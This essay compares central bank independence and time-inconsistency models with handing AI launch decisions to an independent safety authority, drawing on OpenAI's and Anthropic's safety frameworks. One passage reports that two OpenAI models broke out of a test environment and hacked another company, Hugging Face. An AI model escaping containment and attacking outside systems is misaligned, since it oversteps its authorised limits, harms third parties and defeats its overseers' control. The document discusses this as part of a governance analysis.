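# Central bank independence as a model for delegating AI safety decisions

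## What is delegated in monetary policy and in AI safety

Under central bank independence, a government delegates decisions about interest rates to a central bank and accepts that the bank may decide against the government's wishes. New Zealand, Sweden, Britain and the euro countries adopted some version of this, partly because economists had explained why a government that sincerely promises low inflation may later prefer to break the promise.

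Companies that build the most powerful AI systems also make promises, in published policies on the tests and safeguards a model needs before release. When a model is nearly ready and a competitor is close behind, these companies have reasons to interpret their policies loosely. A safety authority with the power to delay or block a launch, or attach conditions to it, might be able to resist pressure to loosen these commitments, as an independent central bank can resist pressure for low interest rates. That depends on how similar the two problems are, and so on what each delegator would be giving up.

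### What a central bank decides

A central bank's main decision is where to set short-term interest rates. The Bank of England sets Bank Rate, the interest rate it pays commercial banks on money they hold with it. According to the Bank's *Inflation and interest rates FAQs*, commercial banks usually respond to a higher Bank Rate by charging more for loans and paying more on savings. Households then spend less, firms put off investment and hiring, and prices rise more slowly. A cut has the opposite effects. A nine-member committee votes on the rate eight times a year. Five members are Bank officials, and the Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, appoints the other four from outside the Bank for fixed terms.

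Low rates are tempting because unexpected inflation can temporarily raise output and employment. Suppose employers and workers set next year's wages expecting prices to rise by 2%. If low rates then cause prices to rise by 5%, firms earn more on what they sell but still pay the agreed wages, so hiring looks profitable and unemployment falls. At the next wage round, workers ask for raises that match the higher inflation, and unemployment gradually returns to its original level, with prices now rising by 5%. Many economists of the 1950s and 1960s thought a country could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps showed that this trade-off holds only in the short run (Nobel Prize, *Popular information*, 2004).

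Kovner (2026), in *Resisting the Siren Song of Easy Money*, points out that governments facing re-election may favour growth now at the expense of what comes later. But in 1977 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that even a government with exactly the same aims as its citizens would face the same temptation, so electing better-intentioned politicians would not solve the problem. Once people have agreed to modest wages because the government promised low inflation, a little surprise inflation looks like the better policy. This problem is called time inconsistency, which means that the plan that is best when announced is no longer best for the planner once others have relied on it, even if nothing unforeseen has happened. Workers and employers can see the temptation, so they stop believing the promise and build higher inflation into wages, and the country gets higher inflation without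 the extra jobs.

### Safety frameworks and launch decisions

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which tests and safeguards apply before it trains or releases a powerful model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI capabilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in speeding up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. The framework addresses harms large enough to kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or to cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

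Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relies less on fixed thresholds. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them.

Developers write their own safety frameworks, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires major developers to publish a framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about compliance (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Developers may still rewrite their frameworks.

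Top executives normally make the launch decision, which is the decision to release a model or put it to wide internal use. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards. Under *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group then recommends to the company's leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, make the final determination and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. However, the board and the trust must both approve if the case for going ahead leans heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway. At both companies, executives who answer for revenue ordinarily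 also judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

A safety commitment requires little sacrifice when a developer writes it, because the models that would trigger it mostly do not exist yet. Keeping it is harder just before a launch, when the company has spent the money on training, customers are waiting, and a rival may get there first. The company can estimate the cost of another month of testing, but the harm that testing might prevent is uncertain and would fall largely on outsiders. Anthropic concedes in its policy that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, an indefinite hold on its largest planned run of that kind, and monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power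 as the work it monitors.

The claim that pressure peaks before a launch is inferred from incentives, and the record is mixed. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports a consistent pattern of companies not keeping commitments that conflict with releasing a model. Yet OpenAI slowed a release despite the drawbacks just listed. On 7 August 2026, it concluded that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and delayed the release to add safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI released the model on 3 September with stricter isolation and wider monitoring, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

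So executives can hold a launch back, but it is less clear how far this generalises. The slowdown came under unusually intense scrutiny, after an embarrassing incident in July in which two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). The company that wanted to launch also decided when the delay should end. And a delay of a few weeks is easier to accept than a year-long one with a competitor about to release.

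### Entrenching a text or delegating a decision

In economics, a commitment device is a step taken now to guard against one's own later temptation. Kovner illustrates it with Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. A policymaker can create a commitment device by making the text of a promise hard to amend. The alternative is to leave room for judgement but give the decision to someone who does not share the temptation.

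A good deal of writing on central banks conflates binding policy by a rule with delegating it to an independent body. Kydland and Prescott considered long-run rules that would be difficult to change. Debelle and Fischer, in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be*, observe that a strict monetary rule does not need an independent central bank, only a technical institute to carry it out. Debelle made the same point in the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*. Delegation is useful only where somebody has to exercise discretion. Monetary policy requires discretion because a rule rigid enough to restrain a tempted government would also restrict its response to an oil shock or a recession. Later research, and most of the reforms that followed it, therefore focused on changing who decides.

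Rigid rules work no better in AI safety. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some of the changes addressed outdated methods. In 2024, for instance, the company dropped a fixed sixfold buffer from its testing rules because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise figure. The February 2026 rewrite changed the commitments themselves. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it states that it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. A revision two months later made the policy stricter by letting the trust demand an outside review of the company's risk reports. If the 2023 text had been impossible to amend, Anthropic would be stuck with tests it no longer believes in. But because the company can amend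 it, outsiders have to work out whether each revision reflects what the company has learned or what it wants.

Relying on a protected text has a second weakness, which is that whoever applies the text can interpret it away without changing a word. OpenAI's launch of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 is an example. OpenAI treated the model as its first at the High level in cybersecurity. For that level, the company's framework lists, among other things, safeguards against misalignment (roughly, a model working against its developers' intentions) when the company uses the model internally on a large scale. In a note, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, calls this wording ambiguous and gives an "intended meaning". Under that meaning, the safeguards are necessary only if the model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry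 out a long sequence of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed that the model lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no robust test for it and was relying on proxies.

OpenAI's reading has some basis in the text. The words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy do appear in the framework's table, but only in the column that describes the risk, not in the one that lists the safeguards. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore California's law. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Whoever is right, OpenAI attached a condition to an obligation when the obligation would have been inconvenient, without amending the framework. OpenAI may have meant the condition all along, but nobody outside the company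 could check, and the company had an interest in the answer.

The July incident led to a similar argument over the Critical level. A model can qualify as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown software flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought that OpenAI's models had reached that level on a plain reading, but he acknowledged that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough to count. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about this.

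Making amendments harder can add to the problem, since it makes a convenient interpretation more valuable. At Anthropic, changing the policy requires a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, approval by the board and consultation with the trust. Interpreting the existing policy is a judgement call for the Responsible Scaling Officer. Delegation to a safety authority would not eliminate such calls. Debelle and Fischer note that even a central bank ordered to hit a fixed growth rate of money must make technical decisions about how to hit it. But delegation can give these decisions to someone with less to gain from a lenient interpretation.

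### Goals, instruments and practice

Debelle and Fischer distinguish goal independence, the freedom to choose the final aims of policy, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose how to reach aims that others have set. The Bank of England has only instrument independence, because the government sets a 2% inflation target and the Bank's committee picks the interest rate. New Zealand's central bank worked in the same way under a contract with its government. Debelle and Fischer wanted elected governments to keep control of the goal and write it into a clear mandate against which the bank could be judged. They did not think that more independence was always better, because bringing inflation down quickly can deepen a recession, and they saw no reason to leave that trade-off to officials who were immune to political pressure.

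In AI safety, the goal would be the level of risk and the kinds of harm that a developer or a society is willing to accept. The instruments would include the choice of tests and safeguards and the decision on whether a particular model may launch. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does not fully control either the goal or the instruments, because it works within a framework and leadership can overrule it. A safety authority based on the British model of central banking would be given its goal by somebody else but would make the final decision on a launch.

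The pattern only partly fits AI safety. Inflation is a number that statisticians publish every month, whereas OpenAI's standard is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An authority that decides what counts as sufficient is choosing part of the goal, even if its charter gives the choice of goal to someone else.

Independence also depends on more than written powers. Legal independence consists of protections in statutes, charters or contracts, such as fixed terms and limits on dismissal, while actual independence is how freely a body decides in practice. Kovner notes that Congress redesigned the Federal Reserve's governance in 1935, but the Fed's actual independence took longer to develop. Its 1951 agreement with the Treasury was a notable step. Drawing on several decades of research, Nagel (2026) concludes in *Central bank independence* that legal independence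 lowers inflation only when actual independence backs it up.

A safety authority could have full legal power to block a launch and still rely on the developer for its staff's salaries, early access to the model and the computing time to test it. Executives who controlled these resources would seldom need to overrule the authority, because they could limit its testing instead, for example by providing the model on a Thursday and asking for an answer by Monday.

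## Why a policymaker breaks a promise it sincerely made

Central bank independence takes effort to set up and is easy to undermine, so a government needs a good reason to grant it. The reason economists usually give comes from an argument in Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Kydland and Prescott wanted policymakers to follow fixed rules and, as Nagel points out, were not trying to justify independent central banks. Nor were Robert Barro and David Gordon when they applied the argument to inflation in 1983.

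In 1977, Kydland and Prescott found that discretion could give worse results than a rule, even if policymakers know how strongly and how quickly their measures work and everybody agrees on what policy should achieve. Milton Friedman had earlier defended rules on the ground that policymakers know too little about these effects. According to *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, discretion appeared at least as good as any rule before 1977, because a policymaker with discretion could always do what a good rule would have prescribed, or something else if that seemed better.

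### Flood plains, patents and savings

Suppose a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a certain flood plain, because protecting them would cost more than living there is worth. It announces that it will never build dams or levees there. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But once the houses exist, protecting them is better than letting them flood, and a government that cares about the residents will build the levees. People can work this out in advance, so unless a law forbids construction, they build on the flood plain and the government pays to protect them.

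Kydland and Prescott's other simple example is patents. The promise of a temporary monopoly encourages companies to invest in research. But once an invention exists, the monopoly only keeps its price up, and the efficient policy is to cancel the patent and let anyone copy the product. If a government did this regularly, there would soon be few new inventions. Hardly anyone recommends it, because economists who study patents ask how long protection should last as a general rule. Kydland and Prescott complained that economists advised monetary policymakers to do whatever is best given the current situation, advice the same economists would have found absurd for patents.

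*Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2004) gives a starker example, taxes on savings. A government must raise a fixed sum from wages and from the income on savings. If it could commit in advance, it would limit the tax on savings income to avoid discouraging saving. Once people have saved, taxing that income can no longer discourage them, but taxing wages still discourages work. The government's best policy is then to take all the income from savings before taxing wages. People foresee this and save nothing, so the government has to raise the whole sum from wages, and both tax rates end up higher than if it had committed.

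Kydland and Prescott suspected that something similar was happening in the oil industry in the 1970s. Some people wanted to tax away the oil companies' "excessive" profits and argued, correctly, that this could not affect investments the companies had already made. But companies deciding whether to look for new oil could expect the government to use the same argument again.

In each example, people have to decide something before the government acts, and their decision depends on what they expect it to do. When the government makes its plan, it considers how the plan will affect those decisions. By the time it acts, people have already decided, so it no longer has a reason to consider that effect. Its best choice therefore differs from the one it planned, except in special cases, such as when people's early decisions do not depend on what they expect.

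Kydland and Prescott's planner breaks its promise even though its preferences stay the same throughout and it gives full weight to the future. In ordinary weakness of will, by contrast, preferences change, as when Odysseus wanted one thing before he heard the sirens and another while he was listening. Economists had been studying plans that fail for that reason since the 1950s, beginning with Robert Strotz. Kydland and Prescott wrote that the case against discretion was not that policymakers are "stupid or evil". Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, where nobody's goals conflict.

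### The one-period model of inflation

Kydland and Prescott sketched how the argument applies to inflation in a few pages. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, added an account of how the public forms its expectations. They wrote their model in terms of unemployment. A common restatement uses output instead and has two equations:

L = ½π² + ½λ(y − k)²

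y = π − πᵉ + ε

The first equation measures how bad an outcome is, and the second describes how the economy works. The symbols have these meanings:

- L is the loss, which the policymaker wants to make as small as possible. It has no natural unit, so only comparisons between losses matter.
- π is inflation, in percent. The ideal rate is zero here, but one could equally read π as the distance from a 2% target.
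- πᵉ is the inflation that the public expects when it agrees on wages.
- y is output, measured as a percentage above or below its natural level. The natural level is the output the economy produces when inflation matches expectations and nothing unusual happens.
- k is the policymaker's target for y. If k is 4, the policymaker would like output to be 4% above its natural level.
- λ (lambda) is the weight on missing the output target, compared with a weight of one on inflation.
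- ε (epsilon) is a shock to output, such as a bad harvest or a jump in the oil price. It is zero on average, and nobody can predict it when setting wages.

Employers and workers first agree on wages, using their inflation forecast πᵉ. The shock then arrives, and the policymaker observes it before choosing inflation π. Real central banks control inflation only loosely and with a delay, but the result does not depend on this simplification.

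Barro and Gordon argue that a sensible policymaker can want output above its natural level because that level is too low. Income taxes and unemployment benefits lead people to work less than would be best for society as a whole, and a government that has to raise revenue cannot remove all such distortions. The policymaker in the model therefore wants higher output for the same reason the public does.

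Under discretion, the policymaker takes πᵉ as given, because the wage agreements are already in place. Substituting the second equation into the first and setting the derivative with respect to π equal to zero gives

π + λ(π − πᵉ + ε − k) = 0,

and so

π = λ(k + πᵉ − ε) / (1 + λ).

The public knows that the policymaker will reason in this way. Its best forecast is the average of the right-hand side, and since ε is zero on average, that means

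πᵉ = λ(k + πᵉ) / (1 + λ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 + λ) and cancelling λπᵉ leaves

πᵉ = λk.

This is the inflation bias. Putting it back into the earlier equations gives actual inflation of λk − λε/(1 + λ) and output of ε/(1 + λ). The target k appears only in the result for inflation, so the policymaker's wish for higher output raises inflation by λk and has no effect on output.

### A worked example

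Suppose λ is 0.5, k is 4, and there is no shock. The table gives the possible outcomes, including one in which the policymaker keeps a promise that nobody believed.

| Case | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output | Loss from inflation | Loss from missing the output target | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to zero inflation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Cheating a public that believes the promise | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 1.78 | 2.67 |
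| Discretion | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Zero inflation when the public expects 2% | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Under commitment, inflation is zero and everyone expects it to be zero. Output stays at its natural level, four points short of the target. That shortfall accounts for the whole loss of 4, and monetary policy cannot permanently reduce it.

Now suppose the public believes the promise and the policymaker is free to break it. The first small amount of inflation costs almost nothing, because the loss from inflation grows with its square, while the extra output is valuable straight away. The policymaker keeps going until the two effects balance, at inflation of 1.33%. Output rises by 1.33% and the loss falls to 2.67. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, call the gain from cheating, here 1.33, the temptation to renege. They stress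 that it comes from the distortions in the economy and not from any peculiarity in the policymaker's tastes. Since the loss measures the public's welfare too, people in the model are better off for having been fooled. (In reality some would not be, such as those who had lent money at a fixed interest rate.)

But people know all this when they agree on wages. If they expected zero inflation, the policymaker would choose 1.33%; if they expected 1.33%, the policymaker would choose 1.78%; and if they expected 1.78%, the policymaker would choose 1.93%. Only a forecast of 2% turns out to be right. At that rate, raising inflation further would do more harm than the extra output would do good. Output is back at its natural level, so the public bears the same loss of 4 as under commitment, plus another 2 from the inflation.

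The last row shows why the policymaker cannot solve the problem just by choosing zero inflation. If the public expects 2% inflation and wages reflect this, delivering zero causes a recession in which output falls 2% below its natural level. The loss is 9, the largest in the table. Barro and Gordon compare recommending stable prices to such a policymaker with advising a firm to produce more from the same inputs. Individual workers cannot solve the problem by being more trusting, either. Each is too small to affect the policymaker's choice, and a worker who alone accepted a lower raise would just be poorer.

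If the policymaker cares more about employment, inflation under discretion rises and output does not change. Doubling λ to 1, for example, doubles inflation to 4%. A higher k has a similar effect. Barro and Gordon inferred that inflation should rise when taxes and other distortions grow, and when a country abandons a constraint such as the gold standard.

The example leaves out shocks, which are the main argument for giving a policymaker any freedom. When events outside anyone's control would cut output by 3%, the discretionary policymaker lets inflation rise one point above what people expected, and output falls by only 2%. A strict promise of zero inflation would rule out this response. With the numbers used here, the strict promise is still better than discretion unless shocks are very large, with a standard deviation above about 4.9% of output. A promise to keep inflation at zero on average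 and vary it only in response to shocks would be better than both, because it would remove the bias and still soften the fall in output. But the policymaker would still be tempted to add a little extra inflation, and outsiders would find it harder to tell whether it had kept this promise.

### What the result depends on

The inflation bias requires a target above the natural level. If k is zero, λk is zero too, and the policymaker has nothing to gain from surprising anyone. In the example without a shock, commitment, cheating and discretion would all give zero inflation and no loss.

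It also requires people to look ahead. If they always expected last year's inflation to continue, announcements would not affect wages, and there would be no point in making a promise about inflation or in breaking it. Kydland and Prescott assumed rational expectations, meaning that people make the best forecast they can from what they know, including about the policymaker's aims. They admitted that economists were still debating whether real forecasts are this good, but their general argument only requires that people can partly predict policy, as when investors expect tax cuts in a recession.

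Finally, the policymaker must have no way to bind itself. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress could legislate rules for monetary policy that took effect only after two years. Most wages would then be agreed after the decision, making a surprise almost impossible, but the delay would also rule out a quick response to an oil shock. The one-period model also excludes reputation. A policymaker that faces the same public again next year may keep its promise for fear of not being believed then.

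Economists dispute whether these conditions explain much actual inflation. US inflation peaked at 10.5% in 1975 and at 9.6% in 1981, and the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2003) described time inconsistency as one of the most influential explanations. It accounts for why governments kept promising to bring inflation down and kept failing. But Romer and Romer argue that economists have overemphasised it as a source of failures in monetary policy. Other possible causes include two jumps in oil prices and a mistaken belief in a permanent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. A government that held this belief would have chosen high inflation even if it had been able to bind itself.

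### Do central bankers aim too high?

People with experience of central banking have criticized the assumption that k is above zero more than any other. Alan Blinder, vice chairman of the Federal Reserve from 1994 to 1996, recalls in *Central Banking in a Democracy* (1996) that he told a conference during his term that a central bank could help to reduce unemployment by pushing total spending "up to the level of capacity, but not further". In the model's terms, he was recommending a k of zero. He thought this was entirely conventional and that central banks all over the world already did it, whatever they said in public. In *Monetary Policy Today* (2006), Blinder wrote that he considered the debate about inflation bias over, though he allowed that others might disagree. By then, academics normally used a loss function with the natural level of output as its target.

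In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, McCallum (1995) also objects that a central bank's average rate of inflation and its response to recessions are separate choices, so it can respond to shocks while keeping average inflation low. This objection does not depend on the exact value of k. McCallum concludes that economists should not presume that a central bank will produce an inflation bias merely because nothing binds it.

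McCallum is right that such a policy is feasible. In the worked example, though, a central bank that follows it has to pass up a reduction in its loss from 4 to 2.67 every time the public believes its promise. The bank has a reason to resist, since it knows everyone would be worse off if the public stopped believing it. But in a single period the public has already made its forecast, so the bank can still gain by breaking the promise. McCallum's central bank therefore needs another motive, such as concern for its reputation or a k of zero.

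Blinder himself discusses a weakness in his claim. He doubts that a central bank should mind low unemployment if inflation is not rising, and asks whether the United States suffered any loss when unemployment fell to 3.9% in the late 1990s. But he also cites Alex Cukierman's argument that the inflation bias returns if policymakers dislike high unemployment more than low unemployment. Suppose that k is zero and λ is 0.5, that shocks of plus and minus 3% are equally likely, and that the central bank minds only when output is below its natural level. It would choose inflation of 1.2% in bad years, to soften the recession, and zero in good years. The public would come to expect the average of 0.6%, so average output would be no higher. A central banker could therefore honestly deny aiming above the natural level and still produce a small inflation bias.

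A more important reply is that Blinder was describing people who already worked at an independent central bank, so their restraint is not evidence of what elected politicians would do with the same powers. Blinder thought that politicians who set monetary policy from day to day would be "sorely tempted" to inflate too much, because the costs of reducing inflation come first and the benefits arrive gradually. On this view, the government's k is the one that matters, and a central bank whose own k is zero still needs protection from the government. This would also weaken the case for Kenneth Rogoff's later proposal to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, because a central banker who aimed only for the natural level would be enough.

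Politicians can also want inflation for reasons unrelated to jobs. The Cleveland Fed's *Time Consistent Rules in Monetary and Fiscal Policy* (2012) observes that voters notice a smaller pay packet or a higher sales tax, but may be slow to recognise that the government is raising money through inflation. Surprise inflation also reduces the real value of government debt. Barro and Gordon calculated that, with US public debt at about $1 trillion in 1981, each extra percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government. That was more than the $8 billion the Federal Reserve raised that year by creating money. Lenders learn to expect this and ask for higher interest rates, so the government again gets the inflation without the lasting benefit.

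Recent events in the United States confirm part of this reply. Nagel describes research by two Bundesbank economists, Ivan Frankovic and Sören Karau, on how markets reacted to President Trump's pressure on the Federal Reserve after he returned to office in 2025. They measured price changes around his social media posts and selected press reports. Government bond yields fell when the pressure rose, which suggests that investors expected looser monetary policy. Share prices and the dollar also fell, but expected inflation did not rise and, if anything, fell slightly. Nagel thinks investors were more worried about the integrity of American institutions than about inflation. Political pressure is therefore easy to observe, but in this case inflation expectations did not respond as the Barro–Gordon model predicts.

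Blinder's politicians inflate because they are impatient, whereas Kydland and Prescott's planner is patient and would inflate anyway. Both accounts predict lower inflation in countries with more independent central banks, so cross-country evidence of that pattern cannot show which is right. Longer terms of office might be enough to cure the politicians' impatience, but the planner would still need a way to bind itself or a delegate who did not want the extra output.

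## Whether AI launch decisions have the same problem

A developer that publishes a safety framework wants people to rely on it long before the company has to act on it. Researchers choose employers, customers sign contracts and legislators decide how much to regulate based partly on what the company promises to do with models that do not exist yet. Wage bargaining follows the same order, since employers and workers settle wages before the government chooses inflation. But developers can also have reasons besides this timing to loosen a commitment, and an independent authority would help with only some of them.

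### A launch game

Suppose a developer promises not to launch a powerful model without certain tests and safeguards, and outsiders decide whether to believe it. Their trust is worth 5 to the developer, in arbitrary units, because it attracts staff and customers and keeps regulation light. Later, when the model is ready to launch, keeping the promise reduces the developer's gain by 3 through delays and lost sales. Breaking it reduces the gain by R, which includes fines, resignations and bad publicity. The table gives the developer's total gain.

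| | Keeps the promise | Breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders believed it | 2 | 5 − R |
| Outsiders did not believe it | −3 | −R |

By the time of the launch, the developer either has the 5 or has missed it, so it only needs to compare 3 with R. If R is 1 and outsiders believed the promise, the developer gets 4 by breaking it and 2 by keeping it, so it breaks it. Outsiders who foresee this will withhold their trust, because relying on a broken promise hurts them. For example, a researcher may have turned down a better-paid job, or a legislature may have decided it did not need a law. The developer then does best to promise nothing and get 0, even though it would prefer to be believed and keep its promise, which would give it 2.

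If R is 4, the developer keeps its promise without any help. Time inconsistency therefore arises only if the developer loses more than R by keeping the promise. The loss must also be below 5, or the developer would not want to bind itself even in advance. When both conditions hold, even a selfish developer has a reason to give the launch decision to an authority that gains nothing from the launch. If outsiders expect the authority to keep the promise, the developer gets its 2.

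The game assumes that outsiders know R. Wage negotiators can look at years of inflation figures, but a researcher with a job offer has no comparable record of kept and broken safety promises. Suppose outsiders gain 1 from relying on a promise that the developer keeps and lose 1 if the developer breaks it. They should rely on the promise if they think R is more likely than not to be above 3. A developer with an R of 1 can gain the 5 by convincing outsiders that its R is 4, then break its promise later. Even if outsiders' estimates are right on average across developers, they could be badly wrong about a particular one.

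### Four reasons to loosen a commitment

In the launch game, nothing unforeseen happens. The developer knew when it made the promise that keeping it would reduce its payoff by 3, and it breaks the promise because it already has the trust. This is true time inconsistency, which an insulated decision-maker can prevent.

Changing a plan because of new knowledge is a different matter. Suppose the developer discovers before the launch that a promised test, which would cost 3, does not detect anything dangerous. Outsiders with the same information would drop the test too. Anthropic gave this kind of reason in 2024 for abandoning the fixed buffer in its testing rules. An insulated authority needs enough discretion to make such changes. It can also make them more credible, because outsiders have less reason to suspect that a test was dropped for convenience if whoever dropped it has no stake in the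 launch.

Competitors that do not hold back can raise the cost of keeping a promise and reduce its value. Suppose a competitor is about to release a similar model without safeguards. Waiting now costs the developer 6 instead of 3, because customers will leave, and it protects fewer people, because a dangerous model will be available anyway. Since trust is worth only 5, a developer that had foreseen this would not have wanted to bind itself. An authority inside the company could still block only that company's launch. If a single authority could delay both launches, neither company would lose customers to the other and the cost would return to 3.

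Finally, the harm may fall on outsiders, and the developer may never have fully weighed it. Suppose that launching without safeguards would do an expected harm of 10 to people who have no dealings with the company, and that the safeguards would cost 6, so society should want them. A developer that gains only 5 from the safeguards will not promise them, or will promise something weaker. Its plan is too lax from the start, and it does not change its mind before the launch. This problem does not arise in the inflation model, because Barro and Gordon's policymaker has the same aims as the public.

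Insulation alone does not solve this last problem. An authority told to protect the developer's long-term interests would make the same mistake, however secure its members' jobs were. To avoid it, the authority's mandate would have to require it to count harm to outsiders, and a developer that does not care about that harm has little reason to write such a mandate.

### Anthropic's rewrite

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required safeguards for each level of dangerous capability. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic was supposed to pause. Version 3.0 of the policy turned these requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's own commitments now centre on risk reports and a "Roadmap" of safety goals, which the company can revise. Anthropic argued that if one developer stops while less careful ones carry on, the world may be no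 safer.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped METR, a group that evaluates AI models, develop the idea of such policies in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) puts more weight on design flaws than on rivals. He argues that the old requirements came from an abstract idea of what would keep risk low, without enough attention to what the company could achieve. People generally understood the next level to require protection against state-backed hackers stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic's leadership thought its models might well reach that level within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models' use so much that the effect would be similar.

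Karnofsky also thought the old approach had expected too much of capability tests. Anthropic switched on its third level of safeguards in May 2025 because its argument that the danger was small had become too weak to rely on. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected this "grey zone" to last a long time, and thought that a company pausing alone during it would seem to be raising a false alarm.

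He does credit the old policy with some success. He thinks that without it, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, in the areas of chemical and biological weapons. The work required many teams with other priorities to cooperate, and they did so because the goal was public and had the leadership's support. If he is right, falling short of the policy had real consequences inside the company, so R was above zero.

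But serious consequences also put pressure on the people who decide whether they apply. Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it found that a model had crossed the next line. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He defends the company and does not think it made any unreasonable calls, but his account is first-hand testimony of the temptation in the launch game. His remedy was to remove the automatic pause, so that staff could describe the risk honestly. A central bank reformer would have kept the pause and let someone who would not be hurt by it decide whether it applied.

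Anthropic could have wanted to bind itself even if a pause of several years would lose it far more than trust is worth, because when it adopted the policy in 2023, it did not know whether dangerous capabilities would arrive before the safeguards. Suppose there was a 10% chance that they would, and that the company would then lose 30 by pausing. The promise had an expected loss of 3 and brought in trust worth 5, so it was worth making. If the unlucky case arrives, the company faces the full loss of 30 and wants to get out of the promise, like an insurer that collects premiums for years and then refuses to pay for a large fire. This is still time inconsistency, because the developer knew the unlucky case was possible when it made the promise.

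Karnofsky's recollections partly fit this story. He writes that he already thought security against states was unachievable if powerful AI arrived very soon. He supported the goal anyway and assumed companies would eventually "figure something out". This was his own thinking before he joined Anthropic, so it does not show what the company's leaders expected.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied in a comment on Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would prevent the company from backing out later. In almost every such conversation, he says, they told him to hold Anthropic to its thresholds. Habryka accepts that the text always allowed revisions, but recalls that employees frequently dismissed people who, like him, predicted this one. He had thought security against state hackers was unachievable, and expected Anthropic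 to change the requirement before it had to meet it.

The two men therefore agree that the old requirement was unworkable. Habryka complains that Anthropic let people rely on it, and he regards the rewrite as a broken promise. Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but he wants people to judge the new policy on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is wrong. This addresses what Anthropic should do now better than it addresses Habryka's concern, which is how far people could trust a future promise from the company. Karnofsky adds that he has a document on when a unilateral pause would be right, but it is private, so outsiders cannot rely on it.

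Karnofsky rejects the comparison of competition between AI companies to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting although both would be better off if both held back. He believes some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would exploit a pause too, so his point seems to be that these companies would not hold back in return. In that case, a voluntary agreement would probably fail as well, and only somebody with power over all the companies could slow them down.

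The rewrite probably had several causes. Anthropic learned from experience that test results are hard to interpret. Rivals' behaviour was a real constraint, though the company had anticipated it from the start in a clause that let it loosen its commitments. The pressure on capability findings most resembles the problem in monetary policy, and an insulated authority could have relieved it. But if that authority had also enforced the old text, it might have stopped Anthropic for years without slowing anyone else.

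### Astra and the missing standard

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework listed no safeguards for models at the Critical level, which would require the most demanding ones. OpenAI promised to halt development until it had specified some, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. It had not done so by the night of 6 August 2026, when it concluded that Astra might already be at the Critical level.

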